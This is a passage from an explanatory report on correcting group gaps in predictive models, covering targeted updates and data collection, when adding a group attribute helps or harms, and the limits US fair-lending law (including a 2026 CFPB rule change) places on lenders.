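| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Full retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The advantage of the targeted update is uncertain. Its 95% interval for everyone (72.8 to 76.8) overlaps that for full retraining (71.0 to 75.0). The difference in the last column is larger, but those intervals are very wide and also overlap. The researchers selected the group in that column because full retraining had done badly for them, which favours the targeted update. Still, the targeted update did at least as well on average while leaving predictions for about half the population unchanged.

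A lender can't apply this directly to two groups scored by the same model. The lender can update a model deployed in Louisiana for that state, but an update for group B has to use the group attribute. Without it, the lender must give applicants whose other features match the same prediction regardless of group, as a pooled model already does.

Collecting more data from a region raises fewer difficulties. Liu and colleagues added 250 records from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, drawing them either from the whole territory or only from the region they had identified. The records from the region improved accuracy more in a comparison of five types of model, though they call the result preliminary.

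Targeted collection helps most when the region contains few members of a group. In the version of the loan data with three group B borrowers in the cell, collecting 250 more from that cell would reduce the standard error of their repayment rate from 0.28 to 0.03. A random sample of 250 from group B would add about one borrower to the cell. Liu and colleagues caution that targeted collection can raise ethical and privacy concerns for marginalised groups.

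### Adding the group attribute to a model

If a gap remains after these checks, a modeller can add the group attribute to the model or fit a separate model to each group. Both options reduce the systematic error of a pooled model, but each separate model has data from fewer people.

Suppose a lender has an accurate repayment rate for group A in some cell. Applying it to group B produces an error equal to the conditional gap. Using group B's own observed rate removes that error but adds sampling noise. If group B's true rate is p, the two options have the same average squared error when the number of group B borrowers in the cell is

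p(1 − p) / gap²

With rates of 0.80 and 0.60, the lender needs 0.24/0.04 = 6 borrowers in every cell that it models separately. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, it needs 75. Below that number, separate estimates make the predictions worse. The lender would need 79 and 1,090 people per group to detect these gaps reliably, so a separate estimate can improve predictions even when there are far too few borrowers to establish that the gap exists.

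A compromise is to let only a few relationships vary by group. Zink and colleagues added two terms to their cancer model, one for race and one for the combination of race and family history. The AUC for Black participants barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611. However, the model without race had underestimated their risk, and the new one was better calibrated. Black participants, who were 69% of the sample, went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk.

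Adding a group attribute to a model doesn't always correct its errors for a small group. In the census data that Pfohl and colleagues analysed, the income model was miscalibrated for people whose race was classed as "Other". Adding race as a feature didn't fix this, but fitting separate models did. They suggest the single model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was relatively small.

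A group adjustment based on a mistaken explanation can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised estimates of kidney function by about 16% for Black patients, on the assumption that Black Americans have more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. Zink and colleagues also warn that adding race to a model may not help if the model overfits or predicts a biased outcome.

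### Legal limits in US lending

A US lender generally can't use these methods to decide who gets a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex and certain other characteristics, with limited exceptions for age. A lender that approved group A and refused group B in the same cell because of race would break this law, even if its predictions were accurate.

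The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed the rules that implement the Act in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), the agency now holds that the Act doesn't cover *disparate impact*, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. A disparate-impact claim could challenge, for example, a pooled model that treats everyone alike but overestimates group B's risk in one region. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Other laws, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, are separate from this rule.

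The rule also restricts special programmes, which are one way of responding to a gap. The Act lets creditors set them up for economically disadvantaged people or to meet particular social needs. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the new rule prohibits or restricts programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The NCLC says that for-profit lenders have practically lost the ability to offer special programmes.

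A lender can still record savings for every applicant, measure income consistently and give all borrowers the same access to payment extensions. These changes don't require the lender to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision. To check whether the changes have closed the gap, however, it needs group labels, which it generally can't collect for most loans other than mortgages.
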